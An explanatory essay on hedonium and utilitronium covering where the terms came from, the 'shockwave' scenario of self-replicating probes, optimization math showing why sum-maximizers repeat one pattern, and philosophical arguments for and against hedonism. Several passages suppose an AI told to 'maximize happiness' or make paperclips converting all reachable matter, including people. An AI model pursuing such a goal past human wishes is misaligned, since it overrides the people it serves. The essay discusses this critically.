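# Hedonium and utilitronium: filling the universe with copies of one optimal pattern

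## What hedonium and utilitronium are

Hedonium is a hypothetical kind of matter, arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resource. It comes up mostly in a scenario where a far-future civilization, or a machine it built, takes apart asteroids, planets and eventually stars, and turns all the usable matter within reach into copies of a single small device. The device feels intense bliss and does nothing else. It has no plans and no company. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total happiness that results, think this would be the best thing that could happen to the universe. Many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) think it would mean losing nearly everything worth having.

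### The terms

The names are modeled on an older word, computronium, which means matter arranged to do as much computation as possible per unit of mass, energy or time. Utilitronium is the general case, matter arranged to score as high as possible on a given measure of value. "Utility" has its decision-theory sense here, a number that ranks outcomes by how well they serve some goal, and the goal can be anything. The wiki entry *Utilitronium* on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, uses the standard example of the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. For that machine, utilitronium is paperclips, which feel nothing and need not make anyone better off.

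Hedonium, also called orgasmium, is utilitronium when utility is measured as pleasure. The wiki on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, defines it as "a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness" in constant supreme bliss. The wiki also uses the verb "tile", which is common in discussions of the subject. To tile the universe is to fill the available space and matter with copies of one pattern, as tiles cover a floor.

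Writers don't always distinguish hedonium from utilitronium. The philosopher David Pearce, who has long argued for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, writes "utilitronium" where others would write "hedonium". Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, describes it as matter and energy "optimised for raw bliss". *Hedonium*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, records a sense broader than Pearce's but narrower than the paperclip usage, in which utilitronium is whatever a given utilitarian thinks ultimately matters. For a preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy people's preferences rather than increase their pleasure, it would be satisfied preferences. The paperclip usage, the widest of the three, is the most useful because it separates the question of what a machine with a given goal would build from the question of whether the result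 would be good.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines hedonium as matter in the configuration "optimal for the generation of pleasurable experience", in a passage reproduced on the quotation page *Hedonium*. This definition specifies what the matter does but not what it is made of, so hedonium's physical form remains unsettled. Bostrom then supposes that the maximizer makes computronium and runs euphoric digital minds on it, in which case hedonium is computronium running a particular program. This works only if running the right program is enough to produce pleasure. If pleasure depends instead on the chemistry of living cells, a computer running such programs would contain no pleasure, and hedonium would have to be something closer to tissue.

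### Where the words come from

The ambition to maximize pleasure across the universe is older than the terms "hedonium" and "utilitronium". In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist F. Y. Edgeworth compared the physics of particles, subordinate to one maximum of energy, with a social science in which every soul might continually realize "the maximum energy of pleasure". He already treated pleasure as a single quantity to be maximized throughout the universe, but he had in mind the conduct of existing people and did not propose a new substance to experience it.

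The word "utilitronium" can be traced to LessWrong. According to the revision log at LessWrong (2010), a user named PeerInfinity created the wiki entry on 7 June 2010, noting that the idea "isn't easily googlable, but the concept is mentioned in some LW comments". So the word was in use on the forum before that date, though PeerInfinity didn't record who used it first or when. According to an early draft of the entry, utilitronium for utilitarians would most likely be computronium simulating minds at the highest pleasure a mind can have. On the discussion page preserved at LessWrong, another editor objected that this sounded like "hedonistic orgasmium" and asked for a citation. PeerInfinity deleted the sentence, and Vladimir Nesov, a regular editor of the wiki, rewrote the entry that July.

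The word "hedonium" was in use by 9 June 2010, when PeerInfinity, answering the objection, mentioned that pages named "hedonium" and "orgasmium" redirected to the utilitronium entry. That was twenty-one months before Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, published his March 2012 essay on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. The EA Forum's editors credit the word to Shulman, but he can't have coined it, though he may have been the first to base a sustained argument on it.

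In January 2011, a contributor objected to the redirect on LessWrong's discussion page for orgasmium, arguing that utilitronium serves its creator's utility and need not be sentient, whereas orgasmium is supposed to experience the utility. Nesov agreed that the terms differ and corrected the wording, since orgasmium experiences bliss, and utility "isn't necessarily 'experienced'". Much of the confusion between the terms comes from the word "utility", which nineteenth-century utilitarians used to mean happiness, which somebody has to feel, and decision theorists use to mean a score that need not be felt.

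Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the term "hedonium" to far more readers than a forum wiki could. An earlier version of an EA Forum entry cites page 140 of the book for its definition.

### The utilitronium shockwave

A utilitronium shockwave is the process of turning all matter into utilitronium as quickly as possible, spreading from one starting point at close to the speed of light. The first version of the wiki entry already linked to the phrase. Early drafts had the wave moving "at the speed of light"; a later edit added "nearly", since anything with mass must travel slower than light. Pearce used the phrase in Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013, collected in *Social Media Pre-2014* (Pearce 2013), and has done more than most to work out what such a shockwave would involve.

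The usual vehicle for spreading utilitronium is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that can build copies of itself. A probe reaches a star system, mines it, and makes both utilitronium and new probes, which leave for neighbouring systems and repeat the process. No probe has to travel very far, and the number of probes grows with each generation, so the spread continues without further help from its starting point. Pearce describes it crossing our galaxy, then the local cluster of galaxies, then the local supercluster. He expects it to stall beyond that, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and sufficiently distant galaxies recede too fast for any probe to reach. He adds that theoretical cosmology is in flux, so this limit may change.

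"Shockwave" is also apt because the front travels only slightly slower than the light from its launch, so a distant observer gets little warning. If the front moves at 99 percent of the speed of light, it reaches an inhabited planet 100,000 light years away, roughly the width of the galaxy's disc, about 1,010 years after the first light from the launch. At 99.99 percent, the interval is ten years.

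A hedonium shockwave is the same process with pleasure as the measure. The mechanics don't depend on that choice, so a paperclip maximizer with the same probes would spread in the same way.

### Pleasure, totals and sums

The argument from "pleasure is good" to "convert the supercluster" has several steps, and people who reject the conclusion disagree about which step is faulty.

Hedonism about welfare is the theory that pleasure is the only thing good for a being in itself, and pain the only thing bad for it. Knowledge, love and achievement benefit someone only so far as they bring pleasure or prevent pain. Suppose two people have exactly the same feelings throughout their lives, but one lives among real friends and the other among hired actors who never reveal that they are acting. Hedonism implies that the two are equally well off. Philosophers sometimes count pleasure in "hedons" and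 pain in "dolors", words that share their roots with hedonium and with its opposite, dolorium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible. The AI Alignment Forum's *Hedon* gives an example in which an ice cream cone is worth 3 hedons and solving a very hard puzzle is worth 15, but the frustration along the way may subtract 20. The puzzle then totals minus 5, so the ice cream is the better choice. These numbers are made up, since hedons have no standard scale. The lack of a scale matters more for hedonium than for choosing between ice cream and puzzles, because calling one arrangement of matter the best possible producer of pleasure presupposes a scale on which to compare them all.

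Hedonism covers only how well off each individual is. The total view covers whole outcomes: one outcome is better than another exactly when its sum of welfare is greater. If the welfare levels are *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on up to *w*ₙ, the value of the outcome is

*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

Ten people at level 8 total 80 and twenty people at level 5 total 100, so the total view ranks the second population higher, although everyone in it has less welfare. New beings count as much as existing ones. Combined with hedonism, the total view also weakens the link between pleasure and persons. The value-bearers, the things whose welfare is summed, may be lives, but if only pleasure counts they may as well be single experiences, since a moment of bliss adds the same amount whether or not it is part of a life. If pleasure had to belong to a person's life to count, a device that only feels bliss would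 be a very odd candidate for the best thing in the universe. Classical utilitarianism combines hedonism and the total view with the rule that one ought to bring about the best available outcome.

The total view is one of a family of additive theories, on which the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and the value of each part doesn't depend on the others. A happy planet worth 5 adds 5 whether it is the only inhabited planet or the billionth. Additive theories can differ about what the parts are worth. For instance, a theory could count each life at the square root of its welfare, to give extra weight to the badly off. Two lives at 25 and 0 would then score 5 + 0 = 5, and two lives at 9 each would score 3 + 3 = 6. The total view ranks the first pair higher, at 25 against 18. On both theories, a part is worth just as much if something like it already exists elsewhere.

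Separability is the condition that people or places a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. Doctors deciding whether to treat five patients or ten, for example, don't need to know how many people live in the Andromeda galaxy. Every additive theory meets this condition, because the unaffected parts contribute the same amount to both sums and cancel. Getting from separability to additivity takes further assumptions. The average view, which says that the better outcome is the one with the higher average welfare, fails the condition. Suppose a couple could have a child whose welfare would be 5. The child raises the average if everyone else who ever lives averages 3, but lowers it if they average 8. To tell whether having the child would make the world better, the couple would therefore have to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. On the total view, the child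 adds 5 in either case.

### A proposal and a warning

People use the same scenario to support opposite conclusions. LessWrong's editors write that an AI programmed to "maximize happiness" might simply tile the universe with hedonium. Some readers welcome that outcome, while others use it to argue that the things people value for their own sake don't all reduce to happiness or some simple stand-in for it. Both sides agree that if pleasure were the only good, and more of it were always better, a universe of hedonium would be ideal. Supporters accept both premises and therefore the conclusion. Critics are more confident that such a universe would not be ideal than they are in the premises, so they conclude that at least one premise is false. Most of them reject hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good, but a person could keep hedonism and instead reject the claim that more pleasure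 is always better.

Hedonium has a few open advocates. LessWrong's *Hedonism* tag page lists a post by Vittu Perkele titled *A practical guide to tiling the universe with hedonium*. Bostrom, by contrast, warns of a hedonistic AI that leaves out every mental faculty not needed for pleasure. Pearce's position is harder to classify. He thinks classical utilitarians seem committed to a utilitronium shockwave that would convert even human and nonhuman animals, and he asks whether this makes classical utilitarianism a greater threat to intelligent life than negative utilitarianism, which aims only to end suffering. He also asks whether it would really be so outrageous to see the history of life as a stepping stone to "cosmic nirvana". He observes that the prospect of utilitronium "leaves almost everyone cold". For the foreseeable future, he recommends minds that still vary in mood, within a range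 far above the present human one, rather than extinction or hedonium.

Readers of Ozymandias's short story *What I did in the hedonium shockwave* disagreed about whether the shockwave would be bad. The narrator, a girl of six and a half, looks forward to candy for dinner and a mermaid toy on the day the wave arrives, and can't understand why her mother holds her so tightly and says nothing. One reader praised the story for making the horror of the idea clear. Another wrote that they would like the shockwave, and that the sad thing was how upset the parents were. A third thought a universe of optimized experience clearly better than one of countless particular people having wonderful experiences, since it had "so much more area under the curve", but thought it wrong to convert anyone by force.

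## Why maximizing a sum leads to one repeated pattern

A maximizer that adds up value across copies and has limited resources does best by making only the pattern that yields the most value per unit of resource. This is why utilitronium would be uniform, even though its definition doesn't require every piece to be alike. The same reasoning applies whether the maximizer values pleasure or paperclips.

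### One budget and many patterns

Suppose the maximizer has *R* units of some resource, such as energy, and a catalogue of patterns it could build. One copy of pattern *i* costs *c*(*i*) and yields value *v*(*i*). If the maximizer makes *n*(*i*) copies of each pattern, the total value is

*V* = *n*(1)*v*(1) + *n*(2)*v*(2) + …

and the total cost, *n*(1)*c*(1) + *n*(2)*c*(2) + …, can't exceed *R*. Let *r*(*i*) be the amount of resource that goes to pattern *i*. That amount pays for *r*(*i*)/*c*(*i*) copies, so

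*V* = *r*(1) × *v*(1)/*c*(1) + *r*(2) × *v*(2)/*c*(2) + …

The ratio *v*(*i*)/*c*(*i*) is the pattern's efficiency, or value per unit of resource. If the maximizer uses its whole budget, *V* is *R* times a weighted average of the efficiencies, where the weights are the patterns' shares of the budget. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it. So *V* can't exceed *R* times the best efficiency, and it reaches that maximum only when the whole budget goes to patterns with that efficiency. If only one pattern has it, the maximizer uses the whole budget on that pattern.

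An exchange argument gives the same result without averages. If a plan uses resources on any pattern other than the best one, moving one unit from that pattern to the best raises the total, because the best pattern produces more value per unit. The millionth such move adds as much as the first, since neither pattern's value per unit depends on how many copies already exist. The total therefore keeps rising until all the resources go to the best pattern.

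Only the ratio of pleasure to resources matters, so the tile need not be the best experience available. Suppose a rich, humanlike mind uses 250 units of resources to produce 1,000 units of pleasure, while a small device uses 1 unit to produce 5. The mind produces 200 times as much pleasure, but only 4 units per unit of resources, compared with the device's 5. With 250 units of resources, the maximizer can make one such mind and get 1,000 units of pleasure, or make 250 devices and get 1,250.

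*The Saturation View* (2026), a draft on population ethics from the research organization Forethought, treats this result as a serious problem for the total view. On that view, the draft says, no population that a fixed amount of resources could produce is better than one consisting only of identical replicas of "a small number of beings". It adds that human societies have never faced a clean choice of this kind, since attempts to enforce uniformity have tended to make people worse off. Digital minds, if they are possible, would change that. A civilization could search for the most efficient design for a mind, copy it perfectly and run it in enormous numbers. The derivation assumes that *v*(*i*) and *c*(*i*) are the same for every copy, which fits running a program again much better than it fits raising children or growing wheat, where the next one may take more resources or turn out worse.

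### How small an advantage is enough

Suppose the maximizer has 100 units of energy. Pattern A yields 5 units of value per unit of energy, and pattern B yields 4.99. Spending everything on A gives 500 units of value, while an even split gives 250 + 249.5 = 499.5. Each unit of energy moved from B to A adds 0.01, so the maximizer spends everything on A and makes no copies of B, even though A is only about 0.2 percent better.

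Economists call this a corner solution, because the best plan lies at an extreme of the available range. Corner solutions can change abruptly. If a better measurement showed that B yields 5.01, the best plan would switch from all A to all B. A mixture could be optimal only if A and B were exactly tied.

In this example, the maximizer gains little from uniformity. The even split loses 0.1 percent of the attainable value, and a universe with a thousand different patterns, each at least as efficient as B, would lose at most 0.2 percent. Someone who wanted variety could have plenty of it and still get nearly the highest possible total. This would not hold if the best pattern were far more efficient than the others. If B yielded only 0.05 per unit, the even split would be worth 252.5, a loss of almost half. How much value variety sacrifices therefore depends on how tightly the efficiencies of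 possible patterns cluster near the top, and nobody can yet measure that for pleasure.

Uncertainty about the numbers alone doesn't justify a mixture for someone maximizing the expected sum, which weights each possible total by its probability. Suppose A yields 10 per unit if computers can feel and nothing if they can't, with an even chance of each, while B yields 4.99 either way. With 100 units, all A gives either 1,000 or 0, an average of 500. An even split gives either 749.5 or 249.5, an average of 499.5. All A has the higher expected sum, even though the split looks far more prudent. Forethought considers the suggestion that variety appeals to people only as a hedge against error about what has value. A hedge makes sense for someone who is averse to risk, or who expects to learn the answer later and wants to keep some resources free until then.

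### What diminishing returns change

The picture is very different if each further unit spent on the same type of pattern adds less value than the one before. Let *a* and *b* be the energy that goes to A and B, with *a* + *b* = 100, and let the total value be

*V* = 5√*a* + 4.99√*b*.

If A gets all 100 units of energy, the total value is now 5 × √100 = 50. Moving one unit to B loses about 0.25 in value from A and adds 4.99 from B. The maximizer should keep moving energy until one more unit would add the same value to A as to B, which happens when 5/√*a* = 4.99/√*b*. A then has about 50.1 units and B about 49.9. The 0.2 percent advantage that earlier gave A all the energy now gives it only about a tenth of a unit more than an even split.

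| Division of 100 units | Value if copies simply add | Value with diminishing returns by type |
|---|---|---|
| All A | 500 | 50 |
| Even split | 499.5 | 70.6 |
| All B | 499 | 49.9 |

The two columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. The values in the right-hand column roughly follow the pattern described by the Saturation View, on which each additional life or experience similar to existing ones adds less value.

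Diminishing returns don't guarantee that every pattern gets some energy. With the square root, the first tiny amount spent on a new type always adds more value than it displaces, however poor the type. This isn't true of every curve. If A is worth 5 ln(1 + *a*), where ln is the natural logarithm, the hundredth unit of energy still adds about 0.05. A pattern worth 0.04 ln(1 + *b*) adds at most 0.04 per unit, even at the start, so it gets no energy.

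The diminishing returns also have to apply across copies of a type. The additive theory that counts each life at the square root of its welfare applies them within each life instead. Suppose one pattern has welfare 100 and uses 10 units of resources, while another has welfare 16 and uses 2 units. The first produces 10 welfare per unit and the second produces 8, so on the total view it is best to fill the universe with the first. Under the square-root rule, the lives count as 10 and 4, which is 1 and 2 per unit, so it is best to fill the universe with the second. The result is still one repeated pattern, because the thousandth copy adds as much as the first.

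### When uniformity fails

Exact ties are the simplest exception. If A and B both yield 5 per unit, every division of the energy is worth 500, and the maximizer has no reason to prefer a uniform universe to a mixed one. An exact tie between unrelated designs would be a coincidence, but on hedonism some ties could have a systematic cause. Bliss with a faint impression of blue might be exactly as pleasant as bliss with a faint impression of red, and take the same energy to produce. The maximizer could then build many different experiences without lowering the total. But storing and manufacturing many designs probably takes slightly more energy than doing so for one, and any difference, however small, breaks the tie in favour of a single pattern.

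If a pattern can only be copied whole, some resources may be left over. With 100 units and a pattern that needs 30, three copies use 90 units, and a smaller pattern can use the other 10. This hardly matters for a galaxy full of small devices, since the leftover is less than one copy needs.

When more than one resource is scarce, a mix of patterns can be worth more than copies of a single one. Suppose each copy of pattern A needs 3 units of energy and 1 of matter, each copy of pattern B needs 1 unit of energy and 3 of matter, and every copy is worth 4. With 100 units of each resource, the maximizer can make 33 copies of A alone or of B alone, worth 132. It can also make 25 of each, which uses up both resources and is worth 200. A standard theorem of linear programming, the mathematics of maximizing sums under limits, says that with *m* limited resources there is always a best plan that uses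 no more than *m* patterns, so two scarce resources never require more than two. If the maximizer can convert matter into usable energy at a fixed rate, it effectively has only one limited resource, and one pattern is enough again. The resources a pattern needs can also vary by place, so a design that needs few close to a star may be a poor choice in the cold between stars. The maximizer would then use different patterns in different kinds of environment, but the same pattern throughout each kind.

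Patterns that affect each other can make a mixture better than any of its ingredients. Suppose A yields 5 alone and B yields 4.99 alone, each using 1 unit of energy, but placing an A beside a B adds 1, perhaps because the two enjoy each other's company. The pair yields 10.99 for 2 units of energy, or 5.495 per unit, so 100 units make 50 pairs worth 549.5. The maximizer therefore repeats the pair. If a larger group, such as a village, yields the most per unit of energy, it repeats that group instead. Interaction makes the repeated pattern larger, and the repetition stops only if the relevant relation extends over the whole reachable universe, as it would if part of an experience's value lay in its being unlike everything else that exists.

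Complex values alone don't prevent repetition. A maximizer could care about friendship, discovery, art and justice within each society, and still add up the value of separate societies. It would look for the society that achieves the best combination of these goods per unit of resource, and then copy it, down to the same friendships and discoveries. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on utilitronium says that for values more complex than a paperclip maximizer's, "no homogeneous organization of matter will have optimal utility". This is true of values that concern how the parts of the universe relate to one another, including valuing different kinds of society, but not of all complex values.

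Supporting machinery changes what the universe would look like more than it changes the argument. Power supplies, cooling systems and transport produce no pleasure, but no device works without them, so *c*(*i*) must include the resources they use. Including them can change which pattern yields the highest total. If each unit of energy spent on A requires another quarter unit for power and cooling, only 80 of every 100 units go to A. The total for A is then 400, and B yields more, at 499, if it needs no such support. The repeated unit may be a large module, such as a power station with a million blissful devices around it. Hedonium of this kind would not literally be a homogeneous substance, and much of its mass might be radiators.

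Each new pattern needs its own initial investment of resources, which usually favours using fewer patterns. That investment can also make a slightly better pattern not worth developing. Suppose A produces 5 units of value per unit of resources and B produces 4.99, but A needs 10 units of research before the first copy and B needs none. With 100 units of resources, A produces 450 and B produces 499. They are equal at 5,000 units, and at 10,000 A leads by 49,950 to 49,900. For a civilization with the resources of a supercluster, even an enormous research programme would be worthwhile if it improved the pattern by a fraction of a percent.

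Losses from conversion don't shrink with the budget in this way. Suppose the maximizer has already filled a region with B when it discovers A, and conversion wastes 1 percent of the material. Converting a unit of B would then yield 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, less than the 4.99 that unit already yields, so the maximizer leaves the region alone and builds A only in new territory. A long expansion with occasional discoveries could leave rings of different tiles around its starting point, each ring using the best design known when it was built.

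### The rising cost of intensity

So far we have assumed that each pattern has a fixed value and takes a fixed amount of resources. If the maximizer can also choose how intense an experience to produce, the best pattern to repeat may be a mild one. In *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Philip Trammell (2019) considered self-replicating robots that make hedonium under convex costs, meaning that each further step in intensity takes more resources than the last. He argued that the robots would create more total welfare by producing mediocre experiences than by perfecting every planet they reached. The title probably alludes to the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a vast population whose lives consist of Muzak and potatoes and are barely worth living. On the total view, such a population can be better than a smaller one of excellent lives, an implication Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion.

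A simple model reproduces the argument, though Trammell's own equations may differ. Suppose reaching a planet takes 1 unit of energy, giving it pleasure of intensity *u* takes another *u*² units, and the planet's welfare equals *u*. Doubling the intensity then quadruples the energy used for pleasure. With 100 units of energy and plenty of planets, the totals are as follows.

| Intensity | Cost per planet | Planets | Total welfare |
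|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 7 | 50 | 2 | 14 |

The efficiency of a planet is *u*/(1 + *u*²), which is highest at *u* = 1. Below that level, the robots use too much energy on travel for the little pleasure they produce. Above it, the extra intensity takes energy that would produce more pleasure on another planet. More generally, if reaching a planet takes *f* units of energy, the best intensity is √*f*, so the best pleasure is milder when travel takes less energy. If *f* falls to 0.01, the best intensity is 0.1 and each planet takes 0.02 units in total. The robots then have enough energy for 5,000 planets, which produce a total of 500, ten times the previous maximum, from experiences a tenth as intense. If travel took no energy, there would be no best tile, because spreading the energy more thinly would always increase the sum.

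Trammell argues that a finite time horizon raises the best intensity again, because expansion then has diminishing returns. Suppose the robots still use 1 unit of energy per trip but can reach only ten planets before the deadline. They have 10 units for each planet, so they use 1 for travel and 9 for pleasure, and the best intensity rises from 1 to 3. If they can reach only two planets, it rises to 7. Total welfare is 30 with ten planets and 14 with two, both lower than with fifty, but the robots can't do better because no other planets are within reach.

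More realistically, a deadline makes distant planets less valuable but not useless, because the robots reach them with less time left for pleasure. Suppose one planet has ten years left and another has five, and setting the intensity of pleasure takes energy only once, at the start. The robots have 22 units of energy and use 2 for travel, which leaves 20 for pleasure. The best plan gives the first planet intensity 4 and the second intensity 2, for a total of 4 × 10 + 2 × 5 = 50. Equal intensities would give about 47.4. Pleasure would therefore be strongest near where the expansion began and weaker farther away. If maintaining the intensity took energy every year instead, both planets would have the same level.

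The model assumes that energy saved on one planet can be used to reach another, which is doubtful over long distances. Most of a star's energy is useful only near that star, and probes could spread at full speed first and convert planets later. Expansion and intensity would then compete much less. The same trade-off would reappear within each planet, though, where a fixed supply of energy could support many mild experiences or a few intense ones. If each experience needs some basic machinery whatever its intensity, the table applies to experiences as well as to planets.

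In Trammell's model without a deadline, the increasing resources needed for more intense pleasure lower the quality of the repeated pattern without adding variety. One intensity is best and every planet gets it, so the universe is as uniform as before but considerably less blissful. An AI-generated abstract of Trammell's post describes the outcome as "a mix of mediocre experiences", which might suggest more variety than this model produces. A deadline can make the intensity vary, but all the experiences may still be the same kind of pleasure.

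A maximizer will build a mixture if each pattern takes more resources per unit as more of that pattern is made. Suppose pattern A needs a rare element, and the maximizer uses up the richest deposits first. Once another unit of A takes 0.3 percent more resources than the first, A's efficiency has fallen from 5 to about 4.985, and B, at 4.99, becomes the better use of the next resources. Value still adds up across copies, so the variety comes entirely from scarcity. The smaller A's initial advantage, the sooner the maximizer starts making B.

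An experience might also contain more pleasure without being more intense. In *Experience size*, Trammell (2024) argued, by analogy with visual fields and bodily sensations, that experiences have a size as well as an intensity, and that the larger of two equally intense pleasures contains more welfare. Suppose welfare is size times intensity, and an experience takes 1 unit of resources for basic machinery, whatever its size, plus size times intensity squared. An experience of size 1 and intensity 1 then takes 2 units and yields 1 unit of welfare. An experience of size 4 and intensity 0.5 also takes 2 units but yields 2, so the maximizer would prefer larger, milder pleasures. If the machinery has to grow in proportion to size, this advantage disappears, and one pleasure of size 4 yields as much welfare as four equally intense pleasures of size 1, using the same total resources. Maximizing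 the sum then gives no reason to prefer trillions of identical small pleasures to a single enormous one, which would contain as much pleasure without repeating anything.

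## The case for filling the universe with hedonium

A machine that maximizes total pleasure would fill the universe with whichever pattern yields the most pleasure per unit of resource. Supporters of hedonium think this would also be the best thing to do with the universe. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Pleasure is good wherever it occurs.
2. Nothing else is good in itself.
3. More pleasure is always better, without limit.
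4. Engineered matter can produce pleasure far more efficiently than human lives can.
5. Therefore, hedonium is the best use of resources.

The first three premises are claims about value, and the fourth is a prediction about technology. The conclusion is a ranking of outcomes, and it doesn't imply that anyone should start building hedonium, because perhaps nobody yet has the knowledge or the right to decide how to use the universe.

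### Pleasure as the only good

Nearly everyone thinks that some pleasures are good in themselves. Hedonists also hold that a pleasure's source makes no difference to how good it is in itself. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that if a torturer's pleasure in his work feels exactly as good as the pleasure of someone nursing an injured bird back to health, the two pleasures are equally good in themselves. The torturer's enjoyment is still terrible overall, because a disposition to enjoy cruelty leads to so much suffering. If even his pleasure is good in itself, it is hard to see why pleasure in an engineered device wouldn't be.

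Rawlette's reason is that goodness is part of how pleasure feels. She imagines a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. After the scientist has written down the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that can only be described as "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that feeling good is what it means for something to be intrinsically good. This would establish the second premise as well as the first, since knowledge and friendship could then be good only through the experiences they bring.

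The philosopher G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this kind. "Is pleasure good?" seems a real question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not, so he concluded that "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing. Rawlette replies that the first question seems open only because "good" can also mean useful, or good all things considered. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts that pleasure is good, but it is less convincing against someone who agrees that pleasure is good in itself but thinks friendship is too, since that person doesn't seem confused about the meaning of a word.

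Even if pleasure is the only good, each person might have reason to promote only their own. Nobody now alive would then have any reason to make hedonium. Rawlette answers that someone in pain feels that anyone who can help, not only the sufferer, ought to do so, other things being equal. Presumably other people's pain is the same.

Some hedonists argue instead that we know pleasure is good directly, by introspection, much as we know what red looks like, and that we can't know the value of anything else this way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this position meta-ethical hedonism and rejects it. He argues that knowing exactly how pleasure feels doesn't settle whether anyone ought to promote it. He asks readers to imagine Phoebe, a physicist who has firmly refused to enter a machine that would give her a more pleasant but illusory life. A neighbour drugs her and puts her in it anyway, and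 an onlooker is convinced that this is wrong, even if it increases total pleasure. Carlsmith sees no reason to think that introspection makes the onlooker's belief that a hot bath is good better founded than his belief that the neighbour wronged Phoebe. But he acknowledges that Rawlette relies mainly on the meaning of "good", and he thinks there are other interesting arguments for hedonism.

Ben Bramble (2016) defends hedonism about well-being and counts Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham and J. S. Mill among its earlier adherents. He considers the view unpopular today but names Fred Feldman, Roger Crisp, Chris Heathwood and Ben Bradley as notable recent defenders. The argument for hedonium needs a stronger claim, because a hedonist about well-being can consistently think that equality or natural beauty makes the world better without making anyone better off. On that view, a universe of hedonium would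 contain the greatest possible well-being but might not be the best possible universe.

The argument doesn't require people to want only pleasure. Bentham thought that pleasure and pain determine what people do, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies as psychological hedonism. A supporter of hedonium can reject that view and say that people want many things, most of which are good only as ways of getting pleasure.

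### The argument that people already want it

Rawlette believes in objective moral facts, but *Hedonium is AI alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, assumes there are none and argues that its readers would want hedonium if they understood it. The essay defines "valence" as how much a person would prefer to relive a given moment, compared with other moments. Hedonium is then the densest possible packing of positive valence, perhaps a universe of devices that each simulate an enlightened monk at the peak of bliss.

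According to the essay, people who dislike this prospect are mistaking a familiar sign of value for value itself. Suppose Jack has only ever seen $1 bills, so for him a bigger pile of money has always been worth more. Offered a large pile of $1 bills or a small pile of $100 bills that is worth more, he picks the large one, even though he wants the most money. The essay treats variety as the same sort of sign. Many people would choose five seconds on a beach followed by five at a waterfall over ten seconds on the beach, even if every second had the same valence. The essay attributes this to their imagining a little extra excitement when the scene changes, which the stated valence already includes. By the same reasoning, a life spent staring at a blank wall at the maximum possible valence would be better than an ordinary, fairly happy middle-class life.

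The comparison of the beach and the waterfall is useful for checking intuitions about boredom, since hedonium by definition wouldn't be bored. The example of the wall is weaker evidence than it seems. If valence measures which moments a person would prefer to live again, a moment of maximum valence is preferable by definition. But it is unclear whether bliss in front of a wall would be such a moment for someone who also cares about their children.

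The essay also tries to prove that only the sum of valence can matter. It argues that a list of everyone's experiences describes a scenario completely, so nothing beyond the experiences could make one scenario preferable to another. But a complete list also shows how many of the experiences are alike, so the proof doesn't rule out a preference for a varied universe.

### More without limit

The third premise starts from the ordinary idea, rooted in fairness, that a child's happy afternoon isn't worth less because a billion other children are happy too. If the billionth happy child counts as much as the first, it is hard to name a number at which further happiness would stop counting. Even if pleasure within a single life has some limit, a maximizer can always add more separate experiences.

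The argument also requires that pleasure count the same whenever it occurs. Pearce observes that classical utilitarians, who accept this, can't dismiss a shockwave just because it seems remote. With a discount of even 1 percent a year, 10³⁸ happy lives lived 10,000 years from now would together count for about two millionths of one such life today.

### How much the stars could support

The number 10³⁸ comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the best-known estimate of what humanity loses by leaving the stars unused. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, which gives 10⁵⁵ for the supercluster. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second, and simulating enough of its surroundings takes little more. The supercluster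 could therefore run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or, in Bostrom's rounding, about 10²⁹ fewer for every second.

For readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences, Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological humans. If an average star can support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster can hold 10²³, and more than 10¹³ potential lives are lost with each second of delay. A digital population could be 10¹⁵ times as large. Bostrom intended both estimates to be conservative. He sets aside another author's figure of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century because it assumes that a civilization could make productive use of all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

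Bostrom has in mind people with worthwhile lives rather than hedonium. He says the loss would be just as serious for someone who values meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. His argument assumes only that a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are happy or because it comes later. Even these assumptions can be relaxed. If diversity is part of what makes a future good, and each additional person adds less of it, the loss is still enormous as long as some other important part of the good keeps growing with the population. The size of the universe therefore gives almost anyone a reason to want to use it well, but this is a reason to use it for hedonium only if one also believes that pleasure is the sole good.

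Bostrom concludes from the estimate that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades matters far less than the chance of never reaching them. If the stars will be usable for a billion years, raising the chance of settling them by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million years of settlement.

### Hedonium, dolorium and energy

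Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, explains why hedonium would matter so much more than ordinary happiness to a utilitarian who adds up pleasure and subtracts pain. He begins by noting that the Sun's output is many orders of magnitude greater than the energy used by all life on Earth, and exceeds the energy used by animal nervous systems by even more. Shulman gives no figures, but the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ times the 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts used by eight billion human brains at 20 watts each.

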